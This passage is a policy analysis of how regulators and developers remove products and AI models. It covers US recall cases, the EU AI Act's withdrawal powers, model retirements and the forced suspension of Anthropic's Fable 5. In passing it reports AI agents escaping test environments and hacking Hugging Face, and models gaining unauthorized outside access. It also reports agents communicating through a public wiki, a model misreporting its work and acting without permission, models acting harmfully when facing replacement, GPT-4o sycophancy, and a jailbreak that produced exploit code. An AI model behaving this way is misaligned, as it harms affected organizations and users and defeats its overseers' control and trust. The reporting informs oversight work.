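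On May 5, 18 days after the warning, Peloton agreed to stop sales and offer full refunds. Its chief executive, John Foley, apologized for the company's first response. In *Statement of Acting Chairman Robert Adler on the Recall*, Adler (2021) welcomed the deal but complained that 6(b) often forced the CPSC to negotiate for weeks before it could issue a warning. He called the provision a "gag order" that no other federal health and safety agency faced. Bills to repeal it, introduced that April, did not pass.

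The 18 days are only a small part of the delay. Peloton received the first reports almost 29 months before the recall, and for most of that time the CPSC did not know about the danger because Peloton had not reported it. Peloton later paid $19.065 million to settle charges over the late report and 38 treadmills it distributed after the recall.

Publicity worked on Peloton because the company had a famous brand to protect, but it does little to a seller that shoppers have never heard of. In June 2025 the CPSC warned about Laboomkey water heaters, which had caused at least 31 fires, but the Chinese importer would not recall them. CPSC (2025) told owners that they had no remedy and should throw the heaters away. There were 422 recalls in 2025. Mays (2026), in *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, calculated that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated,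 so by that count more than a fifth of the companies did not cooperate.

In July 2026 the government tried a stronger power against a similar heater, sold as Lakkzoom. Section 12 of the act lets it ask a federal court to declare a product imminently hazardous, and the court can then order a recall without waiting for a CPSC hearing. The government had last used the section in 1987, according to Arnold & Porter's *A New Era in CPSC Enforcement* (2026). At trial it would still have to prove its allegations by a preponderance of the evidence, as CPSC (2026) acknowledged.

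The CPSC's burden of proof is much lighter when a written standard exists, because it then has to prove only that the product violates the standard. Mays found that 208 of the 2025 recalls cited violations of federal rules. Those products had caused two minor injuries and no deaths, so the agency had mostly acted before anyone was hurt.

### Medicines and Makena

Drug makers still carry most of the burden of proof after approval, since the FDA can withdraw approval if the evidence no longer shows that a drug works. Even so, removing a drug can take years if the maker resists.

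Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA approved it in February 2011 through accelerated approval, a faster route that lets the agency rely on an early sign that a drug will probably help patients, provided the maker runs another trial to confirm it. That sign came from a trial of 463 women, in which 36 percent of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent on placebo.

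The confirming trial took until 2018 and enrolled about 1,700 women. The results, announced in March 2019, showed no benefit. About 11 percent of the women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the treated women's babies did no better. In October the FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 to withdraw approval. The minority wanted to keep the drug available while researchers ran another trial. The manufacturer argued that most of the women in the failed trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than the American women in the first trial.

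The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and the manufacturer exercised its right to a hearing. At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1, this time for withdrawal. Doctors could prescribe Makena until the FDA withdrew its approval on April 6, 2023, four years after the failed trial.

The FDA did not have to prove that Makena hurt anyone, but the case still took a long time, mainly because the maker had a right to a hearing and sales could continue in the meantime. Congress replaced that hearing with a shorter, mostly written procedure in December 2022. A drug that was killing people would probably have come off the market sooner. The health secretary can suspend an approval at once if a drug is an imminent hazard, a power last used in 1977 against the diabetes drug phenformin. Makers often withdraw dangerous drugs themselves. In 2004 Merck pulled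 the painkiller Vioxx about a week after learning that it had raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes in a trial.

### The regimes compared

The table compares these regimes with the one for cars and with the European Union's AI Act, under which the European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The times depend heavily on whether the company cooperates.

| Regime | Entry rule | Who bears the burden of proof | Who can order removal | Typical time to removal |
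|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | Maker certifies its own vehicles | NHTSA must show a defect or a breach of a standard | NHTSA, after a public meeting | Up to 26 months of investigation on NHTSA's schedule; longer if the maker refuses |
| Dietary supplements (US) | No approval; 75 days' notice for most new ingredients | FDA must show unreasonable risk, or too little safety information for a new ingredient | FDA, by regulation or (since 2011) by recall order; courts | Weeks or months for sudden, obvious harm; over nine years for ephedra |
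| Consumer goods (US) | No approval; safety standards for some products | CPSC must show a substantial hazard | CPSC, after a hearing; courts, for imminent hazards | Weeks or months once the CPSC knows and the company agrees; nine years for Zen Magnets |
| Prescription drugs (US) | FDA approval | Maker, before sale and largely afterwards | FDA; the health secretary at once for imminent hazards | Days if the maker agrees; four years after the failed trial for Makena |
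| General-purpose AI models (EU) | No approval; provider notifies the Commission of models with systemic risk | European Commission | European Commission | Too early to say; its enforcement powers date from August 2026 |

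## The EU's power to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model

As the EU AI Act is worded, the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, would have to prove less to take an AI model off the market than the FDA had to prove against ephedra. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its AI Office handles most of this enforcement. National regulators, who police most other products in Europe, can only ask the Commission to use these powers. The Commission has not yet used its power to have a model withdrawn or recalled.

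### Notification instead of approval

Developers, which the Act calls providers, do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. The Act places the heaviest duties on providers of models that pose systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the House draft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, according to an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Companies know roughly how much computing a training run will use, so many notifications should arrive before release. But notification does not start a waiting period. A provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk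 despite its size, and it can release the model while the Commission considers the argument.

Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The same duties apply to open-weight models with systemic risk, although the Act excuses less capable open-source models from much of the paperwork. As with self-certification for cars, regulators do not check the results before launch, but unlike carmakers, AI providers have no binding standards to meet, only a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more questions.

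Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted.

### Information requests and evaluations

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs. If the answers do not settle whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's online text of *Article 92* lists an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, as one trigger. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

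Under procedural rules adopted on July 20, 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would show what the evaluators looked at. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that a Dutch business association, AI & Partners, objected to the draft rules, saying that employee access differs from one company to the next and that providers could not contest the terms before complying. The Commission kept employee access in the final version.

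Warner's July bill would tie the government's test to the release date. Under Article 92 the Commission tests when it has a reason to, which will usually be after release. European officials may therefore know less about a model at release than the NSA would, even though they would have more power to act on what they learned.

Article 94 gives providers the same procedural rights that EU law gives companies selling ordinary products. Before the Commission takes a measure against a model, it must explain its grounds and normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. If health, safety or another public interest makes the matter urgent, it can act first and hear the provider afterwards. This procedure is much lighter than the one NHTSA must follow before ordering a recall.

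### Article 93

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's online text, lets the Commission take three kinds of measure, but only "where necessary and appropriate." It can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU. It can demand steps to reduce a risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level." It can also have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

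The last measure is the most drastic, but the article attaches no further condition to it. Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand a better filter against questions about pathogens, but not before it can have the whole model taken off the market. The Commission would not have to show that the provider had broken a rule, or even that the model was powerful enough to pose systemic risk.

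The text does not limit withdrawal to providers that ignore the milder requests, though the drafters may have meant it as a last resort for such cases. Leaving the power open makes sense, because if a model were already helping people attack hospitals, consulting 27 governments and then evaluating the model would waste time. Under NHTSA's similar defect power, a car can be recalled even if it meets every standard.

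The Commission would still have to justify a withdrawal or recall in court. EU law requires its measures to be proportionate, so it would have to explain why a milder step was not enough, and it would probably need much of the evidence an evaluation produces to do so. The low threshold would help most in an emergency, when judges tend to accept incomplete evidence. Wilson Sonsini described withdrawal and recall as powers for "serious cases," a limit that seems sensible but does not appear in Article 93.

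The AI Office may begin a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting any measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compared this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behavior. A settlement could put safeguards in place long before a contested case would end. But the Commission would be closing the case based on a promised remedy, which might fail, as Waymo's school bus update did. Under the July rules, the Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments or the measures prove ineffective.

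### A request backed by a fine

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, whereas NHTSA can order them. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that Article 93 contains no express duty to comply, although the Act elsewhere gives providers a general duty to cooperate with the Commission. The request is binding mainly because of *Article 101* (European Commission online text), under which the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a requested measure up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet.

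A company could lose more money by obeying than by paying the fine. Suppose it earns 20 percent of its revenue in the EU, nearly all of it from one model. Keeping that model off the European market for a year would cost it almost 20 percent of its revenue, while the fine would be at most 3 percent. If the fine were the only penalty, the company could rationally refuse. But the Commission could presumably fine it again if it kept refusing, and European businesses would hesitate to build on a model that the Commission had told its developer to withdraw.

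A fine also takes time to impose. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations, which may run to 50 pages. The provider can see the evidence against it and later ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court can also increase it. Meanwhile, Article 93 doesn't empower the Commission to switch the model off itself. The penalty also doesn't clearly grow with each day of refusal, as it would under Warner's bill. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments when it explains how to set the amount, but the power it grants is to impose fines.

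### What a recalled model would be

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, the products built around models, such as chatbots. Withdrawal is any measure aimed at preventing further supply of a system. Recall is any measure aimed at getting a system returned, taken out of service or disabled after it has reached the people who use it. The omission of models looks like an oversight, because the Act's definition of making a product available on the market, a few lines earlier, covers both systems and models. A court would probably adapt these definitions to models, but the Commission and a provider could disagree about how.

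The disagreement would matter little for a hosted model, because switching it off for EU users is both a withdrawal and a recall. Companies that have built the model into their own products, such as a bank's customer service tool, are a harder case. The Act's rules still apply to a model inside another product, and the provider could cut these companies off, but many would need warning to switch to another model. The Commission could instead ask the provider to restrict the model, for instance by closing its most dangerous functions to unverified customers, and save withdrawal for a model it considered too dangerous even with such restrictions.

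Because of the word "aims", a provider could comply with a recall of downloaded weights by trying to get the copies deleted. If it removed its download page, wrote to the business customers it knows about and asked everyone else to delete their copies, it would have a good defense against a fine, even if nobody deleted anything. Many open-weight models have licenses that the developer cannot revoke, so people who ignored the request would often be within their rights. The Commission can address an Article 93 request only to a provider, so getting copies off model hubs or out of app stores would depend largely on other EU laws.

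The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, as long as they put a model on the EU market. A provider from outside the EU must generally appoint a representative there whom the Commission can contact. Article 93 refers only to the EU market, however, so an American company could satisfy a withdrawal by blocking European users. Blocking them works well enough for a model that manipulates its users, since the people at risk lose access. It does little against hacking, because someone in another country could still use the model to attack a Dutch port. A company might prefer to withdraw the model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June when the American government barred only foreign nationals, but the Commission could not count on it. A developer with no staff or money in Europe could ignore both the request and the fine.

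### Interim measures

The Commission's July rules contain the EU regime's closest equivalent to a release veto. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case that could lead to a fine, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market." There must be an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the provider has infringed the Act. PPC Land read the draft as a power to pull a model from the market before any formal finding. The wording is also broad enough to cover a model that has not yet launched.

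This power is narrower than a drug regulator's veto because it requires an infringement, and danger alone would not be enough. If a provider had skipped its risk assessment, the Commission would have an easy case. If the provider had assessed the model carefully, found a serious danger and released it anyway, the Commission would have to argue that the provider had failed in its duty to reduce the risk. The provider could reply that most of its duties do not begin until the model is on the market.

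A court challenge would probably also question whether the Commission can order interim measures at all. The Commission adopted the July rules under two provisions that let it set out the details of evaluations and the procedure for fines. Neither mentions keeping models off the market, and EU law does not allow the Commission to give itself new powers in rules of this kind. By contrast, EU legislators wrote the Commission's power to order interim measures against large online platforms into the Digital Services Act itself. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so an interim order only does the same thing sooner. Article 101 does not list disobeying an interim measure among the grounds for a fine, so the Commission would have to base any fine on the infringement that led to the order.

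### August to December 2026

Before August the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that it warned could be very useful to hackers. The Commission met Anthropic several times about the model but had not obtained access to it by May, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). A spokesperson said that this would change, if necessary, once the AI Office had its powers.

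The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after those powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was less simple than its title, "Simple request for information." Mätzler added that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their safety duties. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which draws on press agency accounts, reported that more than 30 providers received requests, mostly companies that had not yet had informal contact with the AI Office.

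On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay," and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known for weeks before the company spoke publicly. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported late, the failure for which General Motors and Peloton paid penalties.

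At the Commission's daily briefing on September 11, Regnier responded to a journalist's question about OpenAI's agents by saying that it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases." By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These tests do not seem to have been an Article 92 evaluation, since Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos before the Commission could demand it.

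The AI Office's most serious case so far concerns two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. It found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relied on a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests partly concerned whether providers run models in environments they cannot break out of. The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9.

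It is unclear whether the Act covers the escapes. It exempts research, and lawyers have argued that models still in testing fall under that exemption. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg in early December that the escapes could nonetheless count as a failure of risk assessment. They expected formal proceedings in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of December 6, it had not announced an evaluation under Article 92 or a measure under Article 93.

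### Whether the threat is credible

The AI Office has some advantages over other regulators. It alone enforces these rules, so it avoids the uneven enforcement across 27 countries that has slowed European privacy law. It also supervises few companies. In June, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, where most have technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, 2026, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A month later, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. NHTSA's defects office has about twice as many people but covers the whole car industry.

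Christoph also pointed to the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of that law's duties taking effect, and other platforms took notice. The Commission has moved at a similar pace since the AI Act's powers began, with requests after three weeks and talk of formal proceedings after four months. It has also set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could matter a great deal because in the ignition switch, ephedra and treadmill cases, the company had the evidence long before the regulator did.

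However, the number of companies may be a poor measure of the workload. A thorough evaluation of a leading model can take a specialist team weeks, and the companies release new models every few months. Christoph considered the AI Office badly under-resourced and wrote that very few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times as many as the safety unit has. The AI Office has meanwhile taken on other work, including supervising chatbots and other systems built by the same company as the underlying model.

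The Commission's record on speed is also mixed. It opened its case against X in December 2023 and did not fine the company until December 2025. Almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in, it was still reading OpenAI's answers, although Article 93 would have let it request a restriction without waiting for them. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if these fail. This approach is a reasonable way to get documents from companies that want to stay on good terms with the Commission, but it is slow when a model is dangerous, and the Commission has yet to show that it can act faster.

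Withdrawal would not have helped much with the summer's incidents, because the agents escaped while the companies were testing them, and Article 93 deals with a model's supply to the market. A company could withdraw a model from every customer in Europe and still run it in its own laboratory.

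## When developers withdraw hosted models themselves

Developers regularly withdraw hosted models without any regulator asking them to. Anthropic retired eight Claude models between January and November 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. It retires models mainly to free computing capacity for newer ones, and a retirement planned months ahead is very different from an emergency withdrawal. But developers have also removed a few models in a hurry, and their accounts of these removals give an idea of how fast a hosted model can be withdrawn and how its users react.

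### How a developer changes or removes a model

People use a hosted model either in the developer's own app, such as ChatGPT, or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Every API request names a model. The name "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" refers to one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A name without a date is a label that the developer can move to a newer version, so a customer's software may start getting a different model without the customer changing anything.

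A developer can withdraw a hosted model by rejecting requests for it or by sending them to another model. Anthropic's API returns a "not found" error when a request names a retired Claude model. Google used both methods when it retired Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision in July 2024. It told customers by email that prompts saved in AI Studio, its web tool for developers, would switch to the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash, while API calls to the old model would fail. Rerouting keeps the customer's service running, but on a model the customer may never have tested.

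New versions often reach users in stages. OpenAI first tries a ChatGPT update on a small number of users and compares their ratings with everyone else's. According to *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog critical of the industry, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to business and security partners first in September 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the paying subscribers who had to wait. Subscribers disliked the wait, but a developer that finds a fault at this stage has to withdraw the model from far fewer people.

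A hosted model may run on servers that the developer does not manage. Anthropic's retirement dates cover its own API and the cloud services it operates, but Amazon sets its own schedule for its Bedrock service, and Google does the same for the copies of Claude it manages. Microsoft normally retires a model on its Azure cloud 18 months after launch, but reserves the right to retire it with shorter notice if it has security or compliance problems. Customers can be unsure whose dates apply to them. In February 2026 an Azure customer asked on Microsoft's support forum whether OpenAI's latest retirements also covered Azure, because they needed to switch "before my prod goes down" (Patel 2026, *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*).

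### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. A week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI watched early use for two days and by Sunday had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This reduced the flattery quickly because it didn't require changing the model's weights. On Monday the company started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and paying users got it later on Tuesday, April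 29, according to The Decoder (2025).

So OpenAI took about two days from recognizing the problem to replacing the model for everyone, and users didn't have to do anything. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts the number of weekly users at the time at 500 million. The rollback was about as easy as a withdrawal can be, because the previous version was only days out of use, most people preferred it, and nobody had had time to build anything around the new one.

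OpenAI's account of the days before launch is less encouraging. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and trusted the trial users' ratings. One probable cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, since people tend to reward a model for agreeing with them.

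Whether or not a court would consider flattery a defect, anyone could notice it by chatting with the model for five minutes, which is why OpenAI found out within a weekend. A model that gave one user in a million good advice on making a poison would not cause a similar outcry. The developer could roll it back just as quickly, but might not start until months later.

### GPT-4o removed, restored and retired

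OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, this time without warning. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that people who relied on the model for life advice could feel "a sudden and unpleasant loss." OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI could restore the model easily because it had never stopped running it for API customers.

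Altman then promised ample notice before any future retirement (Nairametrics, 2026). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. By then only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, probably an underestimate, because it assumed 100 million daily users when ChatGPT had a reported 500 million weekly users almost a year earlier. The group #keep4o (2026) accused the company of a "calculated breach of trust," but OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time.

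Even then, business customers could use the model inside their custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT tailored to a task, until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. API customers kept it for longer. OpenAI will shut down the API versions on January 14, 2027, 17 months after it first tried to remove the model from ChatGPT. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

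### Gemma in AI Studio

On Friday, October 31, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a letter to Google's chief executive saying that Gemma, one of the company's models, had invented accusations of sexual misconduct against her. Late the same day, Google announced that it was pulling Gemma from AI Studio, one of its services, as Whitwam (2025) reported in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*. In a statement included in TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, a use it had never intended.

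This only restricted access, since developers could still reach Gemma through the API. VentureBeat treated the episode as a warning to companies that build on test models, whose owners may remove them at any time. But Google had also published Gemma's weights, as The Register's *Defamation flap sees Google yank Gemma from AI Studio* noted, so anyone with a downloaded copy could keep generating the same falsehoods. Developers later reported in a thread on Google's forum, *Gemma 3 API not working*, that the hosted Gemma 3 models had also disappeared from the API, though the newer Gemma 4 still worked. One said the model had worked the day before.

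Blackburn had no legal power to order any of this. Google, like Peloton, had a brand to protect, and it gave up very little by closing one web page.

### The release OpenAI canceled in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had become worse in two ways. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and it would continue with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) takes these details from a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with the company's head of safety systems. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar," as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

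After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch even when trial users were happy. Sixteen months later, it seems to have kept that promise. This is the best evidence among these cases that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of a product. But this case involved canceling a launch, which disappoints people who have never used the model. Withdrawing a model that is earning money would also mean refunds, broken software and customers leaving for a rival.

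### Notice periods and preserved weights

Developers publish how much warning they will give before a routine retirement. OpenAI sets a minimum of six months for generally available API models, three months for specialized variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline." It doesn't always meet these minimums. It announced the end of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API on October 14, 2026, three months ahead, without explaining the shorter notice. OpenAI's practice in ChatGPT is looser. In 2026 it gave users 90 days' warning for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5, according to The Decoder.

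Anthropic's minimum notice for retiring a model is 60 days. Claude Opus 3 got more than six months, but every retirement the company has announced in 2026 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice. Google publishes the earliest date on which it might retire a model and gives the exact date later, according to a passage of its policy quoted by the commenter jakejohnson on Hacker News. On Google's cloud in 2025, the usual interval between a model's release and its retirement date was a year, judging by Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*. In June 2026, Google gave nine weeks' notice for its Imagen 4 image models, according to its changelog, reposted by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

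These periods give customers time to adapt. OpenAI advises customers to send typical requests to both the old and the new model and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. The periods are not technical minimums, and Anthropic needed only hours to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft have told their customers in advance that a safety problem can cut the notice short, which should make it harder for a customer to complain that an emergency withdrawal broke a promise.

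In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of any it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists, so its models still exist after they are retired. It retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to their number, and it hopes to offer old ones again someday. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, which includes interviewing the model about its retirement, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

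Preserved weights make withdrawal reversible, which matters to a regulator with incomplete evidence. If the Commission withdrew a model and the danger turned out to be imaginary, the developer could switch it back on the same week, whereas a company that has scrapped a production line may never restart it. Anthropic also keeps weights for a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and the company hopes that retiring models more gently will make this less likely.

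### Customers who depend on a model

A regulator that acts only after release may find that people have come to rely on the model, and that removing it gets politically harder every month. The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 supports this worry. The model had been in ChatGPT for 15 months, and OpenAI restored it within a day after users objected. Some of those users knew of its faults. Shortly before the removal, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency." One critic, whose view VentureBeat reported, argued that the campaign to restore the model was itself a symptom, because the model was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If so, the users most at risk from such a model may be the ones who most oppose withdrawing it.

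However, dependence on a model doesn't keep growing. In under six months, GPT-4o went from a model OpenAI could not remove to one that 0.1 percent of users chose each day, because OpenAI had released newer models and adjusted them to copy what people had liked about it. Since leading models change every few months, a hosted model is probably hardest to withdraw while it is its developer's newest and most used. An old model also has loyal users, but few enough that a company can withdraw it despite their objections.

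The replacement users get also matters. In the April rollback they got the version they had been using the week before, and in every planned retirement the developer named a replacement. A regulator that could ask for the previous version would face much less resistance than one that could only ask for a shutdown. But restoring the previous version helps only if the fault is new. If a model is dangerous because it is good at hacking, its predecessor may be nearly as good, and going back far enough to be safe could mean offering a model that customers would no longer pay for. No developer has yet voluntarily gone back that far with a model already on sale.

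Businesses have had at least a few weeks to prepare for nearly all of these changes, so the retirements offer little guide to what would happen if a bank's customer service tool lost its model overnight. The bank might switch in an afternoon if it had already tested a rival's model. Otherwise, it would have to do the checking OpenAI recommends while its customers waited, and it would probably complain to its elected representatives. A regulator that already had the test results on release day could avoid much of this by acting during a staged rollout, when a few partners have the model and most businesses have built nothing on it.

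## The forced suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in under five hours, without its usual 60 days' notice. The Commerce Department had forbidden it to let foreign nationals use the models, and Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. The U.S. government had never before forced a developer to take a leading model off the market.

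### The release and Amazon's report

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released both on June 9. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners in its Project Glasswing, who use it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for everyone else and had filters to block dangerous hacking requests.

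Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the U.S. government and Britain's AI Security Institute among the testers who together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and heard no objection. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said that officials had approved the launch.

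*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In the spring, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, and officials approved it. The company then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

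Then researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power, reported the finding to Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including those from Anthropic's rivals. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

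### The order of June 12

The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat," without saying what the threat was. Digital Today, summarizing a Politico report, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took about 75 minutes to come to the phone and that three more calls followed.

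Anthropic kept the models online, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobeying. The order covered customers in Germany, Canadian students in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers, but not American citizens or permanent residents. Since Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

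American regulators of cars, supplements and household goods have never moved nearly as fast against a company that refused to cooperate. Commerce could act within hours because the law it used requires no hearing, and Anthropic could comply just as quickly because it controlled access to both models. The European Commission could match that speed only in an emergency.

### Two accounts of the bypass

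David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI czar who still advised President Trump, gave the government's side on X the next day, presenting it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside the government. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way around the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls, which it wanted to lift as soon as Anthropic fixed the problem. Sacks said that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition, and that Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one. He denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

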